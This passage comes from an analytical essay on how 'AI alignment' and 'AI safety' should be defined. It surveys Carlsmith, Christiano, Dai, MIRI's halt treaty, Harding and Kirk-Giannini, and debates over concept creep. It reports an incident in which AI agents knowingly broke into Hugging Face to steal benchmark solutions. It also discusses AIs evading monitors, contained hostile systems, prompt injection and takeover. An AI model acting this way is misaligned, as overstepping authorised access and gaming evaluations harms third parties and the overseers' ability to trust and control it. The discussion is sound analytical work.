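If solving alignment means that developers know how to give powerful systems intent alignment, the halt could end while nothing prevented a dictator from ordering such a system to conquer his neighbours. Under Carlsmith's definition the halt would never end, because people have solved the problem only after they have built superintelligent agents, which the halt forbids. The condition could instead be that people know how to build such agents safely, but then somebody has to judge whether they know. Carlsmith remarks in the earlier notes that, strictly speaking, the systems only need to have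 the right properties and nobody has to verify this, but governments deciding whether to lift the halt would need evidence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades. No one could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Before the restrictions were lifted, the conditions to be met might include a years-long record of alignment researchers solving alignment-related problems, an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project.

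Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the halt. They argue that these problems would remain even if researchers solved alignment quickly, and that leaders would probably want years to work on them. MIRI's one-sentence position reads as if solving alignment would be enough to restart development, but in its own team's proposal that is only one of several conditions. A short public statement has to leave things out, but a legislator who read only this one would come away with a different idea of the policy.

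Großmann criticises the statement for treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all. He argues that alignment cannot be guaranteed in general for complex systems in open-ended use, and cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general program, whether it has a given nontrivial alignment property. He acknowledges that such results concern the worst case and that narrow problems may be solvable. The results count against anyone who takes "solved" to mean a proof covering every system and situation, but they do not show that alignment is unsolvable in Carlsmith's sense, which requires no proof.

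His point about scale applies more widely. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion uses. Whether people can tolerate a thousand failures depends on how serious each one is, such as whether it is a bad answer or a stolen weapon. A monitored project like the one Scher and colleagues propose would at least keep someone watching after the halt ended.

### Five cases

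The table applies the definitions to five systems. The last column shows whether people could have a superintelligent version of each system and still have solved the alignment problem.

| Case | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment | Solved in Carlsmith's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-meaning system makes a harmful mistake | Aligned | Not aligned | Possibly, unless the mistake leads to a loss of control |
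| An obedient system serves a malicious operator | Aligned with that operator | Not aligned | Possibly, because the operator intended the harm |
| A system cooperates only because someone pays it | Aligned by the wording, while the pay lasts | Aligned if its effects are good | Possibly, if people can safely get its best work |
| Operators safely contain a system that wants to do harm | Not aligned | Aligned if its work has good effects, unclear if it does nothing | Yes if people also get its main benefits, otherwise only "handled" |
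| An agent knowingly exceeds its authorised scope | Not aligned | Depends on the effects | No, if people cannot stop such agents from doing so |

Carlsmith's definition of going rogue leaves out AIs that do harm because a malicious operator wants them to. If a doomsday cult designs an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, he does not count it as going rogue, even though it behaves just as a rogue system might. An AI general that invades a country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue either, but it would if it refused to hand back command of the army. Older technical fields draw similar lines, which makes these judgments less strange than they may sound. Engineers who work on the safety of nuclear weapons try to prevent accidental detonations, not authorised launches, and nobody infers that they consider an authorised launch harmless.

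Suppose an AI cares only about owning paperclips, takes a job and spends its wages on them. Christiano's definition requires it to try to do what its employer wants, whatever its reason. His model of an aligned system was a human assistant, and most assistants would stop coming to work if the salary stopped. People who expect trade and law to remain more profitable for AI systems than violence may think this kind of alignment is enough, while those who expect a superintelligence to need nothing from humans think only shared values would be reliable. The two groups could agree about everything the system has done so far and still disagree about what it will do when it becomes much more capable. The definition in the earlier notes requires an AI to regard doing the work as its best option apart from a takeover, and paying it might be enough to meet that condition.

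*The contained system.* Christiano used to call his subject "the control problem", but he later distinguished that problem from alignment. The control problem is how to cope with an AI that may have different preferences from its operator, and alignment is one approach to it, which is to prevent the difference from arising. Locking a hostile AI in a secure box may be good control, but it is not alignment in his sense. Carlsmith's definition allows it if people can still get useful work from the AI. One reader of his notes objected that nobody should call the problem solved if the good behaviour came from intense and exploitative control, and suggested ruling out methods much harsher than people now accept for humans. Carlsmith answered that good behaviour in humans also comes from a mixture of decent motives and limited options. But he agreed that it seems odd to call alignment solved when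 the AI systems are like prisoners who would kill their keepers at the first good opportunity.

*The agent that exceeds its scope.* OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though they recognised that their developers had not intended this. The buyer of apples misunderstood what its operator wanted, whereas these agents understood and acted against it. They were still trying to complete a task their developers had set, but an employee who robs a bank to meet a sales target is not trying to do what the employer wants, even if the employer wanted the sales.

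The attack looks like rogue behaviour by Carlsmith's criteria, because it was unauthorised and neither users nor designers intended it. However, it did not lead to anything close to a loss of control.

Investigators also ask different questions depending on which standard they use. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR wanted companies to find out the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand independently how the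 agents had behaved. The harm to Hugging Face is the same whatever the agents' motives were, but a developer needs to know those motives to prevent a repetition, and assessing the damage alone would not reveal them.

### Problems without a name or an owner

Dai objected to the narrow definition soon after Christiano published it. He found the division into motivation and competence useful, but he thought it moved some crucial and urgent problems out of "alignment" and implied that they mattered less, including helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems.

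He also worried that well-meaning systems might do accidental damage. They might give people so much power so quickly that moral development could not keep up, or offer entertainment that nobody could resist. While sincerely trying to help with a moral question, they might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai reported that merely using "alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel he was agreeing to Christiano's priorities.

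Christiano largely accepted the complaint about priorities. He said nobody should use a definition to make some research look more important, and that he should not have given his two reasons for preferring the narrow sense. He didn't think it was obvious that alignment deserved higher priority than the problems Dai had listed. He still wanted to discuss the two separately, because people can only compare the value of two kinds of work if they can tell them apart. He had no strong view about whether his problem should keep the name "alignment", and he later switched to "intent alignment".

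He also asked Dai for a positive argument that the other risks were large. For alignment, he could state one in four steps:

1. If people built advanced AI with their current understanding, there is a good chance that it would not be trying to do what they wanted.
2. The intentions of a sufficiently competent AI would probably shape the future.
3. There is a significant risk that people will become able to build such an AI before they understand it much better.
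4. There is a significant risk that they will then build it anyway.

None of these steps supports work on persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. Christiano sketched a possible start to a separate case for that work, in which human values may be very sensitive to people's surroundings and, if AI transforms those surroundings, a single generation's values might drift far enough to lose perhaps half the value of the future. Dai said he did have arguments, but that earlier discussions had not resolved the disagreement.

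The demand for separate arguments is fair, but it does not fully answer Dai. If a foundation invites proposals on alignment and its reviewers use the narrow sense, a researcher with an excellent argument about the corruption of values may have nowhere to send it, and the argument's quality can't make a difference if nobody is responsible for reading it.

Dai proposed a boundary that would assign this responsibility without including everything. He would include only problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI did not cause but that might be best solved through the design of AI systems. This boundary would include the persuasive moral arguments but would probably exclude much of Christiano's example of high-energy physics. It is still wide, since AI could make many problems worse, including unemployment and war.

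### Alignment and existential safety

People in the field often use "AI alignment" as another name for AI existential safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. This usage wrongly suggests that aligning AI systems is the only way to reduce the danger. A successful worldwide halt would also prevent a takeover by superintelligent AI, without aligning anything. Alignment doesn't guarantee safety either, because a perfectly obedient machine could belong to a doomsday cult, as in Carlsmith's example.

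Success at intent alignment might even increase the risk of authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues warn that whoever developed an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power. They think that on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the superintelligence, and little would prevent permanent authoritarian rule. Such a regime could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because it might permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

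It is still reasonable to think that alignment accounts for most of the problem. Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could probably survive wars, misuse and extreme concentrations of power, and they consider a superintelligence that nobody controls a greater and more irreversible risk. But this is a judgement about the relative size of dangers, and someone who uses "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as synonyms makes that judgement without offering evidence.

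Großmann extends the objection to groups of AI systems. He cites an experiment with models whose developer had trained them to follow written ethical principles. Organisations of several such agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on the ethical criteria. He concedes that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The evidence therefore suggests that good behaviour in one agent may not carry over to a group, but it does not prove that fully aligned agents would fail together.

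He also imagines a small group of hackers who would normally give up on a target because they do not know its software. An aligned assistant explains the system's architecture and helps interpret its logs. Each kind of help is permissible by itself, but together they make the attack feasible. Defenders of narrower definitions could answer that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect. Großmann replies that nobody can tell in advance which small effects will grow into catastrophes. If so, no definition of alignment would let researchers identify those effects in advance. His argument supports monitoring systems after their release, which he recommends, more than it supports broadening the definition of alignment.

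### Choosing goals and achieving them

Christiano's definition concerns how to get an AI to try to do the right thing, and he set aside the problem of working out what is right. Work on biased language models shows that these are different tasks. Großmann describes a method that removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a model's representation of words but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The removal was a mathematical operation, but somebody first had to decide that one association was a harmful stereotype and the other was part of a word's meaning. They could not have avoided that decision by improving the mathematics.

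"Aligned with H" also leaves open who H should be. An AI system in a hospital could try to do what the patient, the doctor, or the insurer who pays for it wants. Engineers might become very good at aligning it with any of them before anyone had considered which one it should serve. People who want "alignment" to cover the choice of goals worry about this because the engineers' success would then benefit whoever operated the system.

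Yet the separation is not complete, because an engineer has to settle some questions about goals to build anything. Christiano considered "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. People often want incompatible things, and what they want can change. Großmann points out that AI systems may cause the change. If millions of people talk to AI systems every day, they may gradually become more willing to let machines act independently, and would then judge the systems by standards the systems had helped create.

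Carlsmith gives the example of a developer whose written rules imply that an AI should lie about its safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. If the people who wrote the rules never considered that situation, it is hard to say what they intended. He thinks such puzzles matter less than they seem to. If the rules turned out to imply that the AI should kill everyone, it would be clear that nobody had intended this. For his purposes, it is often enough to prevent behaviour that the designers would reject after a little thought. But he allows that some borderline cases, including what counts as manipulating a person, could have very high stakes.

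He thinks people who write about alignment have too often conflated two questions: how to stop AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways, and how to make sure things go well if AI systems hold power. The earlier notes suggest that people may not need to give a superintelligence the right values. An AI that answered questions honestly would probably be enough, if people could use its answers to decide what other systems are allowed to do. They could then ask it the moral questions they had hoped its values would settle.

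How much the narrow definition leaves out depends partly on whether moral questions have correct answers. Christiano had described people as having preferences about how their values change, which an aligned AI could follow. Dai thought this framing made the problem look too easy. He observed that mathematicians want their beliefs about mathematics to be true, and do not just have preferences about how those beliefs change. If there are similar truths about what people should value, an AI that faithfully followed everyone's preferences could still help them settle permanently on mistaken values.

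## How wide "AI safety" should be

A narrow definition of alignment is easier to accept if another term covers what it leaves out, and "AI safety" is the obvious candidate. An obedient system that serves a malicious operator has intent alignment, for example, but few people would call it safe. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the term should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased hiring decision or human extinction. They think the definition matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

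### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm don't matter, so privacy research belongs to the field as fully as research on machines that might seize power.

They expect many AI safety researchers to agree with this when asked, but they think the same researchers often speak and act as if it were false. They describe this gap with a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The manifest concept is the one people believe they are applying when they use a word, and the operative concept is the one that determines how they use it. Suppose a landlord sincerely says he lets flats to any reliable tenant, but he always turns away people with children. His manifest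 concept of a reliable tenant is someone who pays the rent, while his operative concept also requires that the tenant have no children.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify a narrower concept in use in the field, the Catastrophic Conception, on which AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. They cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field by harmful consequences in general but describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks. They also cite the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, whose founders said misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

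Most of this evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which are a poor guide to an operative concept, as the landlord example shows. The papers and grant applications that people reject would be better evidence. Some of the statements can also be read differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, to mean the whole field when he writes "AGI safety". He may have meant only part of it, just as a doctor who writes about child health doesn't deny that adults fall ill.

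A review that Kirk-Giannini co-wrote is slightly stronger evidence. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define AI safety as the effort to mitigate harms from AI in general, yet the topics they review include scalable oversight, interpretability and corrigibility, which people worried about very advanced AI have long treated as central. But that may be because they chose topics to which philosophers could contribute most.

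The other narrower concept is the Engineering Conception, on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes that would reduce the total risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the Engineering Conception has to be a claim about these methods. If it meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, it would be the same as the Safety Conception. It therefore excludes both philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power and proposals to license AI models based on the computing power used to train them.

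### Whether the definition is trivial

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the complaint that their definition is too liberal to exclude anything. They answer with examples of research on the ethics and politics of AI that has other aims and so falls outside the definition.

Some of this research concerns legitimacy, such as what gives a government the right to let an algorithm allocate public housing, even if the algorithm does so well. Other research treats transparency as valuable in itself. Researchers working on "algorithmic recourse" look for ways to tell a woman who has been refused a loan what would have had to be different for her to get it. This may help her understand or challenge the decision without helping anyone build a better system. Research on accountability often aims at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Other work studies how AI could help people flourish,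 for example through new forms of political representation. A project with several aims can belong to several fields.

The examples rebut the objection as stated, but they make the boundary of AI safety depend heavily on what counts as harm. Someone who thinks that refusing a person an explanation is itself a harm will count research on recourse as AI safety, and someone who thinks that rule by an unaccountable algorithm is itself a harm will include much of the research on legitimacy.

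Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that work in AI safety assumes that certain outcomes are harmful and measurable, so research that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field. A paper showing that a popular fairness test does not measure unfairness might therefore not count as AI safety research, even though every paper that relied on the test would. This is odd, because research that discredits a diagnostic test still counts as medical research.

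The definition also determines which research belongs to the field, not which systems are safe. *Safe AI and moral AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, points out that a safe system may do some harm. It might have to pick the mildest of several harmful actions, or occasionally cause someone a small inconvenience. A regulator who certifies systems therefore has to decide how much harm is too much, but a conference organiser who uses the Safety Conception doesn't, because research that reduces even a mild harm qualifies.

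### The two purposes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask what a word should mean. They judge a concept of AI safety by how well it explains what makes the field's typical research programmes a single field, and by how well it helps reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

Their argument from the first purpose runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophical work on whether agents have reasons to seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs both belong to AI safety.
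2. What unites them is the aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI.
3. The Catastrophic Conception excludes much typical research, such as work on interpretability and on training with human feedback, because researchers do it on present systems and it applies to harms of any size.
4. The Engineering Conception excludes the philosophy.
5. Any wider definition would add research that does not aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would then hold the field together.
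6. So the Safety Conception explains the field's unity best.

A defender of the Catastrophic Conception would reject the third step. A researcher who tests a supervision method on today's chatbots may be trying to prevent a catastrophe, because she wants the method to work on dangerous systems later. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that she has to assume her results will carry over to future systems. They also object that two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that framed its paper in terms of future systems would count as doing AI safety, which they call gatekeeping. But their own definition also sorts research by its aim. If one team makes an image classifier more reliable to prevent accidents and another does the same to please customers, only the first is doing AI safety, even if the experiments are identical.

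For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and politicians consult experts based on how much they know about reducing it. The Catastrophic Scenario is the same except that only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, only projects and experts that use engineering methods count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think either restriction would make a community less effective, because it would pass over useful projects for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. They add that a narrow idea of safety could help companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

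They conclude from this that research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also think funders should be open to proposals that don't mention catastrophe.

### From membership to priorities

The Safety Conception defines what counts as AI safety, but it doesn't rank the work that qualifies. Dermatology and oncology are both part of medicine, but a hospital can't use that fact to decide how to divide its budget between them. The community in the Safe Scenario does well because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that its members rank projects by merit. A real community could adopt their definition and still fund whatever was fashionable. A foundation could also treat AI ethics and the prevention of AI catastrophes as separate fields and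 still compare proposals from both on their merits.

The definition and the Safe Scenario also differ in that the definition depends on a project's aims, while the scenario ranks projects by their likely effects. Research on recourse might expose a faulty lending system and so prevent a great deal of harm, even if the researchers only wanted to give people explanations. A community that ranked all research by its effects would sometimes prefer such work to projects inside the field.

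Considering a wider range of projects can lead to worse choices only because people judge merit badly. Suppose a funder can support ten projects and receives 100 applications. Ten concern catastrophic harms and would prevent 5 units of harm each, while the other 90 would prevent 3 units each on average. If the reviewers cannot tell good applications from bad and choose at random, they can expect to prevent 32 units, whereas a rule that admitted only the projects on catastrophic harms would prevent 50. But if the other 90 would prevent 6 units each on average, reviewers choosing at random from all 100 could expect to prevent 59. So whether the narrow rule helps depends on whether research on catastrophes is usually more valuable than other research, which the two sides dispute.

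Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warns AI researchers that no technical field, including technical alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply the results. If he is right, whole areas of research are also hard to rank, because a community needs to know who will use a technique, and for what, before it can judge the technique's merit. Defining the field by its good aim may make people more likely to overlook those questions.

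### Common causes and common remedies

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception hides important continuities between social harms and catastrophic risks. In their example, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both appear in their training text. They also think many catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar social harms. For instance, AI might permanently deprive people of political power by undermining democratic processes, a problem that researchers on social harms already study.

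When problems share an origin, it makes sense to look for shared remedies. Here, developers can filter the training text or train the model to refuse both kinds of request. But problems with the same source often need different treatments. If tap water contains both cholera bacteria and lead, for example, chlorine will kill the bacteria but won't remove the lead.

A team working on hate speech could also reasonably tolerate rare failures that a team working on bomb instructions has to worry about. If a chatbot produces hate speech in one conversation out of 10,000, that is a large improvement on one in 100. The same rate may be little comfort for bomb instructions, because a determined person can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts would give that person about a 63% chance of getting the instructions at least once.

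The continuity is also less clear for autonomous systems that pursue their own goals. In their criticism of the Engineering Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from such systems. Parallels with social harms may still be useful, and they suggest that researchers on AI deception should draw on studies of misinformation. But each parallel needs its own evidence, which the example of hate speech and bombs doesn't provide.

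### Rare but extreme risks

Some people worry that research on catastrophes would receive less attention in the Safe Scenario than it does now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that the community would still put preventing catastrophes first if that were the best way to reduce harm. They suspect it isn't, in which case giving it priority makes the world less safe.

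The reply is sound if the community can compare the two kinds of work fairly, but this is very hard for rare events. A one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, which would justify an enormous effort. A one in a million chance amounts to 8,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities, whereas people can count wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition.

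Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to carry out and assess on systems that already exist. They offer this as an argument against the Catastrophic Conception, but it also suggests that reviewers in a mixed field would tend to favor work on present harms, because they could more easily tell whether it had succeeded. A separate budget for catastrophic risks would guard against this bias. It would also protect poor research on catastrophes from competition, so the case for it depends on which of these problems is more likely and more harmful.

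### Accidents and attacks

The Safety Conception includes harms that people cause deliberately. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its capacity to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They complain that recent publications, including the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), have stretched "safety" to cover malicious use.

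Their example is a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may change some of it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't help against Eve, an attacker who changes the message and calculates a new checksum to match. To let Bob detect this, Alice has to calculate the number with a secret key that only she and Bob share. Bob could receive the same corrupted message in either case, but the right remedy depends on whether someone corrupted it on purpose.

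The same reasoning applies to AI. A chatbot may give bad medical advice because its training data were poor, which better data might correct. It may also give bad advice because an attacker hid instructions in a web page it read (prompt injection), which better medical data would not prevent. But safety and security problems interact. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, so Lin and colleagues recommend managing the two together.

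Classifying by intention is harder when a system's owner uses it to do harm. If a dictator orders his own AI to plan an invasion, he intends the harm, so the invasion plan is not a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definition. Their formal definition of security doesn't cover the case either, because he isn't attacking the system, although elsewhere they count deliberate misuse as a security problem.

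When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had a security problem, because it had an intruder to keep out, while OpenAI had a safety problem, because its own system had done something the company did not intend. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives as a safety problem, but the developers of an AI that deliberately works around its monitors need methods designed for an intelligent opponent, even though no human wanted the harm. The distinction between safety and security is therefore useful for identifying who or what caused a harm, but less reliable for choosing tools to prevent it.

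### The case for a narrower meaning

People who fear that AI will kill everyone have an obvious reason to want a separate term for their concern. Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 research agenda and writes online as So8res, uses "safe" in a way few outsiders would guess. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), he counts an artificial general intelligence as "safe" if the probability that its release would kill over a billion people is at most 50%.

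The standard is so low because Soares thinks developers are nowhere near meeting it. He also requires the system to be powerful enough to end the period in which someone else might build a disastrous one. He argues that anyone who could meet both requirements would have solved most of the alignment problem and could probably reduce the risk much further. He compares this to a computing circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can make reliable by running it many times and taking the most common answer. The comparison is loose because nobody can deploy a superintelligence many times and keep the most common result, but he claims only that the knowledge needed to get the risk below 50% would be most of what developers need to reduce it much further.

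If Soares is right, researchers in a broadly defined field would spend much of their effort on harms that matter far less than the one they have no idea how to prevent. However, his essay also shows that a specialist meaning can mislead. A minister told that a system was "safe" would not suspect that it had a 40% chance of killing a billion people. One commenter objected that safety is an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness and careful deployment, rather than a property of a single system that does not destroy the world.

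Soares prefers to call his work "alignment" rather than "AI safety", because "safety" might suggest that a harmless but useless machine would be a success, or that people should never take risks. He sees safety as one part of making the long-term future go well, and that broader aim is close to the outcome definition of alignment.

One compromise is to give "AI safety" a wide meaning and use "AI existential safety" for the narrower work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this too, since they oppose setting up a separate discipline for existential risks under any name. Their position seems stronger than their argument supports. Cardiologists have their own journals and conferences without denying that other diseases are medical problems. The overlap in methods is a good reason for interpretability researchers of all kinds to meet, but it gives someone drafting a treaty to halt the training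 of superintelligence little reason to attend a conference on offensive language.

The meaning of a narrow term can also widen. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes how restrictions on the supply of advanced computer chips come to count as a safety measure because they limit who can build the most capable systems. Rivalry with China may increase existential risk as much as the restrictions reduce it, and people may overlook that trade-off once they classify the policy as existential safety.

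### Whether preventing harm is enough

Other critics think AI safety is usually defined too narrowly. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, objected that large AI companies were apparently investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society, uses the term to mean that how safely a technology works depends on its design together with the organisations, workers, customs and power relations around it.

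The idea soon attracted support from several camps. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, quoted by Data & Society, warned that a narrow view of AI safety would give "an incomplete view of safe AI systems". In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) found considerable overlap in the outcomes the different groups want. Their co-authors include Kirk-Giannini as well as Krueger, who has described the widening of "AI safety" around 2015 as a dilution.

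Most of this is compatible with the Safety Conception. Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* quotes Lazar and Nelson calling for the mitigation of risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. Damage to democracy is a harm, and the Safety Conception doesn't limit the methods researchers may use to prevent it.

In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, imagines a person whose job application an AI rejects for reasons connected with race or gender. She has been harmed, even if the software has no bugs and nobody has hacked it. Unless the system explains its decisions, she may never find out that this happened. The government initiatives of late 2023 required hardly any transparency of this kind, so he fears that an AI that does hidden, structural harm could pass as "safe AI".

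The Safety Conception answers part of this, because it includes research on the discrimination, and also research on explanations if the purpose is to expose discrimination. It leaves out the claim that the applicant deserves an explanation even if the decision was fair. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this, since they place transparency for its own sake outside AI safety. They therefore agree with Deepak P. that safety is only part of what a society should want from AI. He also worries that governments and companies will treat it as the whole.

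*The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) raises a similar concern about a speech by Kamala Harris, then US vice president. Harris defined AI safety to include the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and institutions. Many people welcomed her attention to current harms, but Chen observed that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". If people come to use "safe" for almost everything that matters, they may stop asking what it leaves out. Food safety doesn't have this problem, because people know that safe food need not be nourishing or fairly traded.

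Some critics want more attention to benefits as well. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, Nelson said that ethicists study risks partly because they recognise how important it is to succeed with AI, and she called the alignment approach within AI safety "much too narrow". In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the writer Bentham's Bulldog tells people worried about catastrophe that making AI go well involves much more than surviving it. These are good reasons to study the benefits of AI, but that work does not have to be called "safety".

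### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains the widening of "safety" with an idea from psychology. Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. A concept can expand downward to milder cases or sideways to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The term later expanded downward to unintentional or one-off acts, and sideways to adults in offices and people online.

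Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety engineering: a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, physical injury and severe psychological damage. They argue that "safety" in AI has expanded to include less severe harms to emotional wellbeing. Some researchers now want safety tests for chatbots to measure effects on users' moods, and others propose testing for offensive language. The term has also expanded to cover existential risks and systemic injustices, such as biased lending and the erosion of democracy.

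What counts as creep depends on the starting point. Concern about existential risk is new compared with safety engineering, but in the history of AI as a separate subject it came before concern about car crashes and biased hiring. If one starts from Yudkowsky's fear of a machine that destroys humanity, nearly every everyday harm is a downward extension. Whether extinction is a new kind of harm is also debatable, since killing everyone harms human health. Fearnley and Habli classify it as new because existential risks also include the permanent loss of human agency, which a traditional safety engineer would not have assessed.

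They take no position on whether the expansion is good overall, but one advantage they see is that it may make developers explain themselves better. In industries such as nuclear power, companies write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" could mean many things, a developer has to name the harms it has considered and justify leaving out the rest.

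The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar objection, comparing AI safety with the work of the US agency that protects employees from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

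Neither complaint shows that widening the term is a mistake. Extending "bullying" to include cyberbullying helped people recognise a real harm. To show that widening "AI safety" is a mistake, critics would need evidence that the wider meaning leads people to make worse decisions.

A wide meaning of "safety" would do damage if companies and regulators regularly relied on average test scores that hide serious dangers. Suppose a company gives a model ten safety tests and reports the average. Nine concern offensive language and similar problems, and their scores rise from 80 to 92. The tenth measures whether the model refuses to help with biological weapons, and its score falls from 80 to 60. The average rises from 80 to 88.8, so the company can say the model is safer even though the worst danger has grown. Reporting the scores separately would remove most of the problem without changing what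 "safety" means.

Budgets could also provide evidence. If an institute widened its remit and then did less to prevent severe harms, without a matching reduction in other harms, the widening would look like a mistake unless something else explained the result. It would also be a mistake if it took a problem away from people better able to deal with it. For example, an employment tribunal, unlike an AI safety laboratory, can award compensation to someone who lost a job to a biased algorithm.

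Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal can also be tested. They predict that researchers on social and catastrophic harms will learn from each other if they share conferences and teams. If a method from misinformation research caught a deceptive AI agent, that would support their prediction. If the two groups shared institutions for ten years and never found a use for each other's methods, it would be hard to argue that separating them had been a mistake.

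## How to tell whether a shared word hides a disagreement

Critics of broad definitions often complain that a shared word lets people think they agree when they don't. For instance, researchers who study hate speech and researchers who study runaway machines may both call their work "AI safety" and sign the same statements while wanting different things. To check this, we need to know what kind of difference the signatories have and whether the word has misled anyone about it.

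### Words, facts, values and reasons

Suppose a town council appoints a committee to make the roads safer. Two members differ only over a word if one calls a tyre-wrecking pothole a safety problem and the other calls it maintenance, but both would repair it this week from the same budget. They differ over facts if one expects speed cameras to prevent crashes and the other expects drivers to brake suddenly in front of them. They differ over values if they agree that a lower speed limit would prevent one serious injury a year and add four minutes to most journeys, but only one thinks the delay is worth it. They may also agree on an action for different reasons. For example, both may want to remove a hedge at a junction, one so that drivers can see and the other to make room for a bus stop.

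All four situations occur in AI. Christiano and zhukeepa classified the same mistakes differently largely because they predicted different behavior from well-meaning systems, which is a disagreement about facts. The term "artificial intelligence" can also hide a factual disagreement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) describes some people in AI policy who expect systems that can do all human mental work without supervision, and others who think this is impossible or refuse to take it seriously. Disagreement over whether a rejected job applicant deserves an explanation, even when the decision was fair, is about values.

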